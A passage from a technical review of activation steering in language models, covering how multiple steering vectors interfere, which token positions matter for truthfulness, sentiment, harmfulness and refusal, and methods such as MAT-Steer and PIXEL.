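$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{n^2 + k\,m^2}}$$

If the example above had five vectors, each would contribute 0.41. The loss depends heavily on how long the vectors are relative to the state. With two vectors of length 2 instead of 10, each loses only about 2% of its contribution, so this should hardly affect weak steering.

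Stronger steering can't fully repair the loss either. As two perpendicular vectors of equal length grow, each one's contribution approaches $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ but never reaches it. In the example, one vector alone contributed exactly this much at length 10, so no strength restores both contributions to that level.

When Ghasemi and colleagues added pairs of trait vectors in Qwen-2.5-7B at increasing strengths, the average score on the two steered traits stayed between 2.13 and 2.16 up to half the default strength. At the default strength, it fell to 2.02, and coherence dropped to 45.8 out of 100, from 90.1 at half strength, so the text broke down before the traits appeared. Rescaling could contribute to this, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of overlap or from the damage one long vector would cause by itself.

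Some methods keep the length of the state constant by rotating it towards an attribute instead of adding a vector. Ghasemi and colleagues combined such rotations for empathy and sycophancy in several simple ways, such as summing the changes or applying one rotation after the other. Coherence stayed above 90. Empathy rose from 6.75 to at most 7.56, but sycophancy stayed at about its unsteered score of 1.94. The result of applying two full rotations in sequence depended on their order. Controlling the length therefore protects the quality of the text but doesn't ensure that both attributes can be steered together. However, the comparison doesn't include a rotation for sycophancy alone, so part of the failure may have nothing to do with empathy.

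Rescaling probably doesn't explain the side effects that Bhandari and colleagues found, because they measured the difference between adding a vector and subtracting it. If the vector is perpendicular to the state, adding and subtracting it lengthen the state equally. Rescaling then shrinks every other attribute by the same factor in both cases, so the shrinkage cancels in the difference.

### Moving one vector to another token

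The model rescales each position separately, so moving B's vector to another token immediately removes the rescaling loss at A's token. But the overlap may return at later tokens, which combine information from both positions through attention.

In the prompt "Is Earth flat?", put A's vector at "Earth" and B's at "flat", using the overlapping vectors from the first example. A later token attends to them with weights $w_{\text{Earth}}$ and $w_{\text{flat}}$, this time scaled so that the weights on all tokens sum to one. If the vectors leave the attention weights unchanged, the head's output changes by

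$$\Delta o = w_{\text{Earth}}\,\alpha\, W_V v_A + w_{\text{flat}}\,\alpha\, W_V v_B$$

where $W_V$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into values. This is the same fixed-weight assumption that Zhu and Zhu use when they trade steering positions for strength.

Suppose that $W_V$ copies both numbers unchanged and that the head gives each token a weight of 0.5. A's vector alone would change the output by (1, −0.3). When both vectors are added, at different tokens, the head sums their contributions and the output changes by (0.7, 0.7), so A's effect is again 30% smaller.

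Suppose attributes A and B depend on different heads. A's head passes on only the first number and gives "Earth" a weight of 0.8 and "flat" 0.1. B's head passes on only the second number and has the reverse weights. A's vector alone changes the output of A's head by $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. B's vector subtracts $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, which leaves 1.54, a loss of about 4% instead of 30%.

The same numbers show why it is easy to misread an experiment that adds the vectors at separate positions. The table gives the gains for A and B when we add both vectors at "Earth" and when we move B's vector to "flat".

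| Placement | A alone | A with B | B alone | B with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at "Earth" | 1.6 | 1.12 | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| A at "Earth", B at "flat" | 1.6 | 1.54 | 1.6 | 1.54 |

B's gain with both vectors active rises from 0.14 to 1.54, an elevenfold increase. Most of the increase comes from moving the vector to a token that B's head attends to. Even if B had still lost 30% to interference, its gain would have reached 1.12. An experiment needs to report the score for each vector alone at its new position, because the scores with both vectors active don't separate the effect of a better position from that of less interference.

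The 4% figure depends on several conditions:

- A's heads have to attend much more to A's token than to B's. In this example, the fraction of A's gain that is lost is 0.3 times the weight on B's token divided by the weight on A's token. With weights of 0.2 on "Earth" and 0.6 on "flat", A would lose 90%, far more than when both vectors share a token.
- The heads have to pass on different parts of the hidden state. All heads in a layer add their outputs to the same state at the token that is attending. If both heads copied both numbers, A's vector would contribute $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ in total and B's would subtract $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$, which is 30% again.
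- B's vector must not draw attention away from A's token. It changes the key at "flat" as well as the value, and attention weights compete. Suppose it makes the unscaled attention weight on "flat" in A's head ten times larger. The weights of 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.42 and 0.53, and A's gain falls to about 0.53, a third of what it was alone.
- The vectors have to stay reasonably separate in later layers. "Flat" comes after "Earth", so some of A's vector reaches B's token in the layers above, but not the reverse. The order of the tokens can therefore make the interference one-sided.

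Adding the vectors at different tokens should help most when they are long relative to the hidden states, because the rescaling loss is then large and doesn't depend on which tokens the attention heads attend to. For short, overlapping vectors, the benefit depends almost entirely on attention.

The practical effect of the change in keys is hard to predict. *Knowledge Packs* (2026) steers by editing only the values in the key-value cache because, it reports, arithmetic on cached keys is destructive in models that encode a token's position by rotating its key. A vector added to the hidden state enters before that rotation, so it avoids this problem, but it still shifts attention.

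Li and colleagues successfully steered only selected heads, which gives some reason to think that different attributes depend on different heads. But this doesn't show that the heads serving truthfulness and those serving, say, refusal attend to different tokens, as the example requires.

### Steered states in later tokens and turns

Whichever tokens the vectors are added to, their effects end up in the same key-value cache, so two attributes can interfere even if they are never steered at the same time. Suppose someone steers A throughout the first answer and then switches to B for the second. During the second answer, B's head gives a weight of 0.6 to the first answer and 0.3 to the tokens already steered for B. B's vector contributes $0.3 \times 2 = 0.6$, but the cached copies of A's vector subtract $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$, which is 60% of B's gain.

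Rerunning the earlier text through the unsteered model would replace the cache entries that A altered, but it would take extra compute. The words generated under A's influence would remain and could still affect the answer. Experiments on long conversations have to account for both effects.

Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B toward one of five concepts at a time over 20 turns. Each conversation opened with an ordinary request, followed by fixed questions that made sense only in context. A judge model rated how strongly each reply expressed the concept and how fluent it was. With Contrastive Activation Addition, the share of replies that were both on-concept and fluent fell from 36% to 10%, as the model got stuck in repetition. With the researchers' own vectors, from which they had filtered out variation shared with other concepts, that share fell from 93% to 80%. But with these vectors,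 the share that expressed the concept at all rose from 95% to 98%, so the share that were on-concept but not fluent grew from 2% to 18%, which looks more like oversteering than a fading effect.

The researchers attribute the decline of the other steering methods to the persistent key-value cache, but they didn't isolate its effect. A system prompt that asked for the concept also drifted from 91% to 71%, even though it involved no steered states. The researchers also tuned each method's strength on the opening turn alone, which may have contributed to the decline, because a strength that works for one reply may be too high over twenty.

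There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that the cache alone causes a steady decline. When a method adds its vector at a single layer, the layers below it process only the text, so the state at that layer contains no earlier additions before the vector is added. In the layers above, each head's attention weights sum to one, so if every steered token received the same strength, a head can pass on at most one token's worth of the vector through the values, however many tokens were steered. Contamination through one head should therefore level off once most of the context has been steered. Further decline would have to come from the generated text, from changes in the keys, or from the way several layers combine these effects. Repetition is a plausible cause, because repeated text in the context tends to lead to more repetition.

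*DIAL* (2026), which trains a model to express an attribute at a chosen level by steering every token, tested ten AxBench requests in a single conversation. From the second turn on, the average score was 0.65 lower than when the same requests were asked separately, and by the tenth turn the score had fallen to 0.75. Retraining the method with one to four unrelated turns before half of the training requests kept the score between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. Much of the original decline therefore came from training only on single turns and was not an unavoidable result of keeping steered states in the cache.

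Long conversations also complicate the case for steering once, as Belitsky and colleagues do in the cache and Zhu and Zhu do at the last prompt token. Later tokens have to keep attending to the steered position, and *DIAL* notes that attention to an instruction given only once declines as a conversation grows. A variant of its method that takes the attribute from a line in the prompt scored only 0.12 by the tenth turn when that line appeared only in the first turn, even after the multi-turn training. If attention to a steered prompt token declines in the same way, the effects of two vectors placed at separate tokens could weaken at different rates, and the balance between the two attributes would shift during the conversation even with both strengths fixed. This is still a prediction, because all of these multi-turn experiments steered one attribute at a time.

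## Which tokens matter for which attribute

Steering two attributes at separate tokens works best if the attributes depend on different tokens. Several studies suggest that they do, but these studies measure different things. Some use a probe, a small classifier that predicts an attribute from one token's hidden state. A successful probe shows only that the attribute is readable there. Others extract a steering vector at a chosen token. Only experiments that change the hidden state at some tokens and not at others directly test where to steer.

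### Truthfulness at the answer tokens

The main evidence on truthfulness comes only from probes. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (October 2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues let four Mistral and Llama 3 models answer questions freely and trained linear probes to predict from one hidden state whether the answer was correct. They compared common token positions, such as the last token of the response, with the exact answer tokens, which determine whether the answer is right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford".

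The table gives results for the two instruction-tuned models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), sentences that test for gender bias (Winobias) and maths problems. The scores are areas under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model and dataset | End of question | Last response token | Exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B, Winobias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
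| Mistral-7B, maths | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3-8B, Winobias | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Probes predicted correctness best at the exact answer token in all six cases, though only narrowly for Llama on trivia. This signal was strong just after the prompt, weakened, peaked at the answer, and rose again somewhat at the end of the response. Probes trained on one task often failed on tasks that needed different skills, so there may be no single truthfulness direction to steer along, even at the right token.

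This finding can't be used as a rule for where to steer. The hidden state at "Hartford" exists only after the model has generated that word. To make the model name a different city, you have to change an earlier state, such as the one at "is", which produces the word. Orgad and colleagues also located the exact answer by giving the finished response to a language model, which a steering method can't do while the response is still being generated.

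*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) extends the analysis to the tokens in the question that name its subject and the property asked about. A steering method could act on those tokens before the answer begins, but being able to read truthfulness signals at exact tokens doesn't show what steering there would do.

Two later papers used interventions. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) replaced the hidden state just before a model named one candidate answer in its reasoning with the state from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate next in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position in the same text. This supports the point about "is", that the state before a word has a lot of control over that word. But the next candidate the model names need not be its final answer.

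The same researchers also tried steering along the direction their probe was most sensitive to. Steering at the answer itself, where they expected a clear effect, changed none of 400 answers. They treat the test as uninterpretable because the problem may be the steering method rather than the direction.

*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) tested vectors for correct reasoning at several token positions in arithmetic problems. Steering corrected some answers and made others wrong, with no consistent improvement. Adding the vectors at more positions changed more answers, but mostly for the worse. But Li and colleagues made a model more truthful by steering it during generation, so this failure may be specific to multi-step reasoning, where a correct answer depends on more than a general tendency towards truth.

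### Sentiment at commas and full stops

The evidence on sentiment is older but includes interventions at particular tokens. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models, and studied which tokens the models use it at. The models stored some of the sentiment information at tokens with no sentiment of their own, such as commas, full stops and certain nouns. When processing later tokens, they used this stored information as well as the emotional words themselves. The researchers call this the summarization motif.

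In one experiment, researchers gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which, for example, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The model had to predict whether John feels "excited" or "nervous". The researchers then replaced the attention values at chosen tokens with values from a story with the opposite preferences. Replacing the values for the whole phrase, including the comma, shrank the gap between the model's scores for the two words by 75%, compared with 38% for only the words before the comma and 37% for only the commas.

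The relative importance of the full stops also depended on how much irrelevant text followed the phrases about parties. With none, changing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of changing the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens, it had 1.15 times the effect. The most important token for an attribute can therefore depend on the prompt as well as on the attribute.

A further test used real film reviews that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Removing the sentiment direction from every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, while removing it from the commas alone reduced accuracy to 82%. Removing random directions changed almost nothing. The commas therefore account for nearly half of the loss in accuracy. They account for a smaller share when the effect is measured by the gap between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative", which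 shrank by 71% when the direction was removed from every token and by 18% when it was removed only from the commas.

These experiments show that the model uses the information at commas, but there are three reasons why a comma may still be a poor place to add a vector:

- Removing information tests whether the model needs it. It doesn't test whether the model would respond to more of it.
- In the party stories, the researchers froze the attention weights, because otherwise the model could have stopped attending to the altered commas. Ordinary steering has no such safeguard.
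- The tasks concern the sentiment of text that the model reads, whereas steering usually aims to change the sentiment of text that it writes.

Tigges and colleagues also added their direction during generation, which made the continuation of a film review increasingly negative, but they didn't compare tokens in that test. The more recent *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether the representation of sentiment also varies with how a text uses that sentiment when the events described stay the same. If it does, one direction may not be enough, and a vector extracted from adjectives might not be the right one to add at a comma.

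### Harmfulness and refusal at the end of the prompt

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing two attributes, harmfulness and refusal, at two tokens. It compares the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which is the last of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Both tokens can attend to the entire instruction. The experiments used the chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

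The formatting tokens mattered for refusal. Leaving them out of the prompt reduced the share of harmful requests that the models refused from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

The researchers then read the hidden states at both tokens. Models mostly refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, which makes the two attributes hard to tell apart, so the informative cases are the exceptions. These include harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?" For each exception, the researchers compared the hidden state $h$ with the average state of refused harmful requests, $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$, and that of accepted harmless ones, $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$:

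$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless}})$$

At the last instruction token, the accepted harmful requests mostly had positive scores and the refused harmless ones negative scores, so the states grouped by harmfulness. At the last prompt token, the pattern reversed and the states grouped by refusal. Of the tokens checked, including neighbouring ones, only the last instruction token showed the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

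Next, they extracted a difference-of-means vector at each of the two tokens. The vectors pointed in quite different directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2. Even so, either vector could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% of cases with the harmfulness vector and 100% with the refusal vector. In the other two models, the harmfulness vector caused far fewer refusals.

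To separate the two effects, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Steering that makes the model represent a harmless request as harmful should produce "Certainly", while a general push towards refusal should produce "No". Adding the harmfulness vector shifted answers towards "Certainly", and adding the refusal vector generally left them at "No".

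In this experiment, the researchers wanted to steer only the tokens before the added question, to change the model's view of the request alone. The harmfulness vector worked there, but the refusal vector had almost no effect in Qwen2, so they added it to all the input tokens, including the final formatting tokens. This is direct evidence that tokens that work well for steering one attribute can work poorly for another.

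A full comparison would add each vector at the instruction tokens alone and at the formatting tokens alone, but the researchers didn't report formatting-only results for either vector. In the main experiment, they added the two vectors at different sets of tokens, so the opposite answers could partly reflect position. The refusal vector's failure may also have depended on the added question, which put extra text between the steered tokens and the answer. In the earlier experiment without that question, the researchers describe adding the vector at all the instruction tokens, and it worked very well in Llama 3.

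Later work supports the basic separation. *HARC* (2026) reports the same structure in five model families and also extracts both directions from response tokens. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extends the finding to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. In OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.16. But refusal clearly drew on harmfulness in only two of the four models compared, so the relation between the two attributes varies between models.

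In reasoning models, the last prompt token may also be the wrong place to look for refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) measured how much more strongly the MLPs in six Qwen models favoured refusal words for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. This difference stayed small during the reasoning and jumped just before the first word of the visible answer, whereas harmfulness remained readable throughout. *First Token Matters* (2026) reports that the refusal signal in reasoning models drops sharply at the first generated token. Both results come from reading the states at each position, but they suggest that the last prompt token can play a different role in refusal when a model reasons before answering.

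### Extraction tokens for 512 concepts

*Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan, February 2026) is the largest comparison of tokens across attributes. It varies the extraction position but not the intervention position. It tests 512 concepts in Llama-3.1-8B from five classes: fears, places that someone loves, personas, fields of expertise and moods.

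For each concept, the researchers took 400 general statements and put a prefix before half of them, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage". At each layer, they trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart from their hidden states and derived a steering vector from it. The hidden states came from one of four formatting tokens at the end of the prompt: the marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", the marker that closes the header, or the line break after it. They then added the vectors at every token. GPT-4o judged whether the answers to five questions expressed the concept, and the table gives the percentage that did.

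| Concepts | Opening marker | "assistant" | Closing marker | Line break | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moods | 72.5 | 78.8 | 99.0 | 96.9 | 99.0 |
| Fears | 74.5 | 9.3 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 72.7 |
| Personas | 46.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 33.4 | 62.7 |
| Places | 76.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 77.9 |
| Expertise | 36.3 | 13.5 | 54.7 | 33.9 | 78.6 |
| Average | 61.3 | 26.6 | 49.3 | 39.9 | 78.2 |

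The best token for one class can be nearly useless for another. Vectors from the opening marker succeeded for about 73% of moods and those from the closing marker for 99%, but for fears the same change of token reduced success from 74.5% to 10.3%. The pattern was similar with ordinary difference-of-means vectors, for which success on fears fell from 72.5% to 5.9%. (All these figures are somewhat generous, because the researchers tried several strengths and kept the best score for each question.)

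The usual reason for extracting at the last token is that it has access to the full prompt. But these four tokens are adjacent and can all attend to the user's whole message, so that access can't explain such large differences. The line break, which is the actual last token, averaged only 39.9%.

The final column of the table comes from a rule that picks the extraction token separately at each block. The rule chooses the token that attends most to the prefix, on the assumption that this token has taken in the most information about the concept:

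$$t_l = \arg\max_{t \in T}\; \max_{x \in D^+}\; \sum_{j \in \text{prefix}} A^{(l)}_{t,j}(x)$$

Here $T$ is the set of four candidate tokens, $D^+$ is the set of prompts with the prefix, and $A^{(l)}_{t,j}(x)$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $j$ at block $l$ on prompt $x$. The rule requires no steering runs, which is an advantage because there are $4^{32}$ ways to pick one of four tokens at each of 32 blocks.

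Most of the improvement seems to come from matching the token to the class of concept. Choosing the best fixed token for each class in hindsight would raise average success from 61.3%, with the best single token, to 73.5%. The attention rule adds another 4.7 points, almost all from expertise, where it beats the best fixed token by 24 points. The rule is also somewhat fragile, since ranking tokens by their average attention over the prompts instead of their maximum reduces success for places from 77.9% to 52.7%.

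Success also depends on the labels used to train the classifier. When Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no labels for the prefix with the chosen token's attention to the prefix, average success rose to 94.8%.

None of these results shows where a vector should be added. Vectors taken from the closing marker are excellent for moods, but they might work best when added at the first generated token, at every token, or somewhere else. The multiple-choice experiments in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* show that a vector need not work well at the position it came from.

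### Why a readable token may be hard to steer

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give a formula that helps explain the gap between reading and steering. Suppose you add a small vector $v$ to a hidden state. Let $J$ be the matrix that says how small changes to that state alter the model's scores for each possible next word, and let $r$ be 1 for words that express the concept and 0 for all others. The change in the concept's total probability is then approximately

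$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where $\sigma_p$ and $\mathrm{Corr}_p$ are the standard deviation and correlation over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's current probabilities $p$. For effects on later words, the researchers add up the same expression over the output positions.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the vector changes the output. For an earlier prompt token, this depends on whether later tokens attend to that token. If none do, capacity is zero, even if a probe at that token predicts the attribute perfectly.

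Responsiveness, the second factor, depends on how likely the concept's words already are. If their total probability is $q$, responsiveness is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.5 when $q$ is 50% but only about 0.1 when $q$ is 1%. This might help explain why refusal depends so much on the tokens just before the answer, since "Sorry" is a plausible first word of an answer but very unlikely in the middle of a recipe.

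The third factor, alignment, measures whether the change favours the concept's words over others. When it is negative, adding the vector suppresses the concept.

In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to high-capacity directions. These probes were 3% worse than ordinary ones at detecting concepts, but they improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model.

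A probe also has a reason to prefer different directions from a steering vector. As *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains, the standard linear probe doesn't simply follow the average difference $\Delta\mu$ between two groups of examples. It divides out the variation within each group, with covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$:

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

For example, suppose the groups differ by (2, 1) on average, and the two numbers vary independently within each group with variances of 4 and 0.25. The probe's weights are then (0.5, 4). It relies mainly on the second number because it is less noisy, even though the groups differ more in the first.

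The token where a probe best detects an attribute may not be the token where steering has the most effect. A probe may do well at a formatting token because the hidden states there have fewer irrelevant differences, even if the model makes little use of the information at that token. Tokens where a probe does well are still sensible candidates for steering.

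## Setting the strength token by token

The tokens that matter for an attribute can change from one prompt to the next, as the full stops did for sentiment, so any fixed-position rule will sometimes miss them. A method can instead compute a strength for each token from that token's hidden state. Tokens with a strength near zero then stay almost unchanged. MAT-Steer computes such strengths for several attributes at once, and Prompt Steering Replacement does so for one. PIXEL is described as "position-wise" but mostly adjusts the strength at a single position.

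### A gate for each attribute

In MAT-Steer, which Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, introduced, each attribute $t$ has its own steering vector $v_t$ and its own gate. The gate is a small classifier that turns a hidden state into a number between 0 and 1:

$$g_t(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_t \cdot h + b_t)}}$$

Training sets the weights $w_t$ and the offset $b_t$. At every token, the method adds all the vectors, each multiplied by its own gate:

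$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \sum_t g_t(h)\, v_t$$

It then rescales the result to the state's original length. Each gate depends on only one token's state, but attention has already added context to that state, so the same word can get different gate values in different prompts.

Suppose a model is asked, "My neighbour, who is 78, bought a laptop with her grandson. Who needed help setting it up?" The words "78", "grandson" and "needed help" can trigger a stereotype about age, but "bought a laptop" does not. A good bias gate might therefore be 0.9 at "78" and 0.1 at "laptop". If the truthfulness gate has the reverse values, "78" gets most of the bias vector and little of the truthfulness vector.

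Whether this reduces interference depends on attention, as it did when the two vectors were added at separate tokens. With the overlapping vectors from before, each unit of one vector lowers the other attribute by 0.3. If a later token attends equally to "78" and "laptop", it receives equal totals of both vectors, and truthfulness loses 30% of its gain, as it would without gates. If the head that serves truthfulness gives "laptop" a weight of 0.8 and "78" a weight of 0.1, the loss falls to about 7%.

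### How the gates learn

MAT-Steer trains the gates and vectors together on a loss with four terms:

$$L = L_{\text{align}} + \lambda_{\text{pos}} L_{\text{pos}} + \lambda_{\text{sparse}} L_{\text{sparse}} + \lambda_{\text{orth}} L_{\text{orth}}$$

The alignment term compares the hidden states of examples that show the attribute, $h^+$, with the steered states of examples that don't, $f(h^-)$:

$$L_{\text{align}} = \sum_t \Big( \mathbb{E}\,k(h^+_i, h^+_j) + \mathbb{E}\,k\big(f(h^-_i), f(h^-_j)\big) - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k\big(h^+_i, f(h^-_j)\big) \Big)$$

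Here $k(x,y) = \exp(-\lVert x-y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)$ measures similarity, equalling 1 for identical states and shrinking towards 0 with distance. If the steered states have the same distribution as the positive ones, the three averages cancel. A difference-of-means vector only matches the means of the two groups, whereas this term also depends on their spread and shape.

$L_{\text{pos}}$ penalises open gates on states that already show the attribute and need no steering. $L_{\text{sparse}}$ penalises open gates on the other states too, so a gate should open only where steering improves the alignment enough to be worth the penalty. $L_{\text{orth}}$ penalises overlap between the vectors of different attributes. (As the earlier examples showed, perpendicular vectors can still interfere.)

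Nguyen and colleagues tried weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with the same weight on both gate penalties. For question answering, the best setting gave the gate penalties a weight of 0.9 and orthogonality a weight of 0.1, the smallest nonzero value they tried. These weights are only weak evidence of which terms matter, because the terms have different scales and the weights aren't directly comparable.

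### Results and ablations

The researchers trained MAT-Steer on combined examples for truthfulness (TruthfulQA), toxicity (Toxigen, a test of recognising toxic statements) and bias (BBQ), and tested each attribute on its own dataset. MAT-Steer raised the accuracy of the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B from 51.2% to 62.4% on TruthfulQA, from 50.0% to 57.8% on Toxigen and from 53.1% to 61.3% on BBQ. The best competing method on each test was 0.9 to 1.6 points behind.

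On open-ended writing, MAT-Steer won 55.8% of comparisons against the best other method that intervenes on hidden states, where 50% would be a tie. Its margin over Inference-Time Intervention grew by about 9 percentage points as the number of HelpSteer attributes rose from one to four. That fits the idea that gates help more when more attributes can interfere with each other. But a win rate is relative, so it can't show whether MAT-Steer's own outputs got worse as attributes were added.

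An ablation on TruthfulQA starts from the alignment term and adds the others. The model is the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No steering | 49.91 |
| Alignment only | 53.82 |
| Alignment and orthogonality | 54.37 |
| Alignment and penalty on positive states | 55.48 |
| Alignment and sparsity | 56.73 |
| All terms, no rescaling to original length | 59.88 |
| Full MAT-Steer | 61.94 |

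The penalties on the gates added 1.7 and 2.9 points, while orthogonality added only 0.6. Learning when not to steer seems to have helped more than keeping the vectors orthogonal. But these scores measure only truthfulness, and more selective gates could raise truthfulness even if no other vector were present. Attributing the gain to less interference would require steering truthfulness alone, with and without each penalty, and comparing the results.

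Restoring the state's length probably helps because later layers add their own outputs to the state, and these outputs count for less when the state is too long. It doesn't stop the vectors from competing for a share of the state, because the model already divides each state by its length before using it.

Another comparison in the preprint comes closer to isolating position. It replaces the gates with simpler rules and reports accuracy on all three tests.

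| Tokens steered | TruthfulQA | Toxigen | BBQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.06 | 52.27 | 56.71 |
| Random tokens | 54.37 | 53.63 | 55.24 |
| Last prompt token | 56.14 | 52.38 | 57.04 |
| All tokens equally | 58.09 | 55.92 | 59.74 |
| Gated (MAT-Steer) | 61.94 | 57.59 | 60.32 |

At face value, the gates improve on uniform steering by 3.9 points on truthfulness, 1.7 on toxicity and 0.6 on bias. Uniform steering alone gives half to five sixths of MAT-Steer's gain over the unsteered model, depending on the test.

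However, some of the table's scores appear to come from the wrong model. The table is labeled Llama-3.1-8B, but its unsteered scores on all three tests are identical to those the preprint gives elsewhere for Qwen2.5-7B, and the ablation above puts unsteered Llama at 49.91 on TruthfulQA. The row for steering all tokens also shares two of its three scores with Inference-Time Intervention in Qwen. If only the unsteered row is wrong, the gaps between the rules still hold. If the all-token row also comes from Qwen, it should be compared with gated Qwen, which scored 64.36 on TruthfulQA, and the gap on that test would grow to 6.3 points. The exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain in either case.

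Even a corrected table would not show how the rules compare when each is tuned to its own best strength, or whether attributes need different tokens. Steering every token at full strength pushes harder than steering through gates that are mostly below 1, so a fair test has to tune the strength separately for each rule. The widely differing strength limits for prompt and output tokens also showed this. To test whether attributes need different tokens, the natural control is a single gate shared by all attributes. If it did as well as separate gates, the benefit would come from steering fewer tokens and not from steering different attributes at different tokens.

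The researchers also examined which tokens the gates steered most strongly on FaithEval, a test with misleading passages. One passage claims that leaves grow at the top of trees to collect water. The most strongly steered tokens included "water", "physiological" and "management", and the steered model gave the ordinary answer that leaves grow there to capture sunlight. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the gates filter out misleading content. But in another of their three examples, about why a branch floats, the answer marked correct is "Wood is magnetic", which is what the misleading passage implies. The examples are suggestive at most, and an experiment that steered only the highlighted tokens would be more informative.

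### A weaker showing in another group's tests

Jiang and colleagues tested MAT-Steer against their own multi-attribute method and got much smaller gains from MAT-Steer. Their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are below, with Contrastive Activation Addition for comparison.

| Method | TruthfulQA (MC1) | BBQ | AlpacaEval | Sorry-Bench | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27.5 | 0.608 | 0.12 | 0.491 | 3.76 |
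| Contrastive Activation Addition | 28.4 | 0.629 | 0.29 | 0.493 | 3.77 |
| MAT-Steer | 29.3 | 0.622 | 0.14 | 0.420 | 3.84 |

On BBQ, MAT-Steer gained 1.4 points here, compared with 8.1 in Nguyen and colleagues' tests of a similar Llama chat model. On AlpacaEval, it barely improved on the unsteered model, while plain addition more than doubled the win rate. MAT-Steer also made Llama refuse fewer unsafe requests, though refusals rose slightly in Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B.

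Several differences could explain the gap:

- The tests only partly overlap. AlpacaEval and Sorry-Bench aren't among the datasets that Nguyen and colleagues describe, so the 0.14 is a result on a new task and not a failed replication. On HelpSteer, which both groups used, MAT-Steer had the second-best helpfulness score of the eight set-ups in Llama.
- The scoring differs. Nguyen and colleagues report 51.2% for their unsteered Llama chat model on TruthfulQA, while Jiang and colleagues report an MC1 score of 27.5 for theirs. The models are also slightly different versions.
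- Jiang and colleagues fixed the intervention to the last five tokens, following representation fine-tuning. If this applied to MAT-Steer too, its gates could choose only among those five tokens, which would remove most of what distinguishes the method.
- Nguyen and colleagues searched layers 10 to 22 and tuned the penalty weights separately for question answering and for writing. A rerun with borrowed settings would probably do worse.

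The last point applies to both groups, because each had more reason to tune its own method than its rivals. In Jiang and colleagues' main results table, MAT-Steer raised BBQ accuracy by 0.7 to 1.7 points in each of the three models. The two groups therefore agree on the direction of the effect on bias, but not on whether it is large enough to matter.

### PIXEL and the smallest sufficient strength

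*PIXEL* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) computes the steering strength from geometry and has no trained gate. To find an attribute's direction, it runs the same question with contrasting instructions, such as one that asks for verified facts and no myths. These prompt pairs contain no answers, so the direction can't encode the difference between a right and a wrong answer format.

PIXEL takes two differences from each pair of prompts. One is the difference between the hidden states at the last prompt token. The other is an average of such differences over the end of the prompt, covering a tenth of its tokens but never fewer than three or more than eight. A 50-token prompt, for instance, gives an average over five tokens. The method stacks both kinds of difference over many examples, finds the two directions along which they vary most, and adds these together. (Such directions have no natural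 sign, and $d_1 + d_2$ is perpendicular to $d_1 - d_2$, so the result depends heavily on how one sets the signs.)

The strength is the smallest $\alpha \ge 0$ that brings the state's cosine similarity with the attribute direction up to a threshold $s$. Let $v$ have length 1, and split the state into a part along $v$ and a perpendicular remainder, $h = a v + u$, where $u$ has length $B$. Adding $\alpha v$ changes only the first part, so the new cosine is

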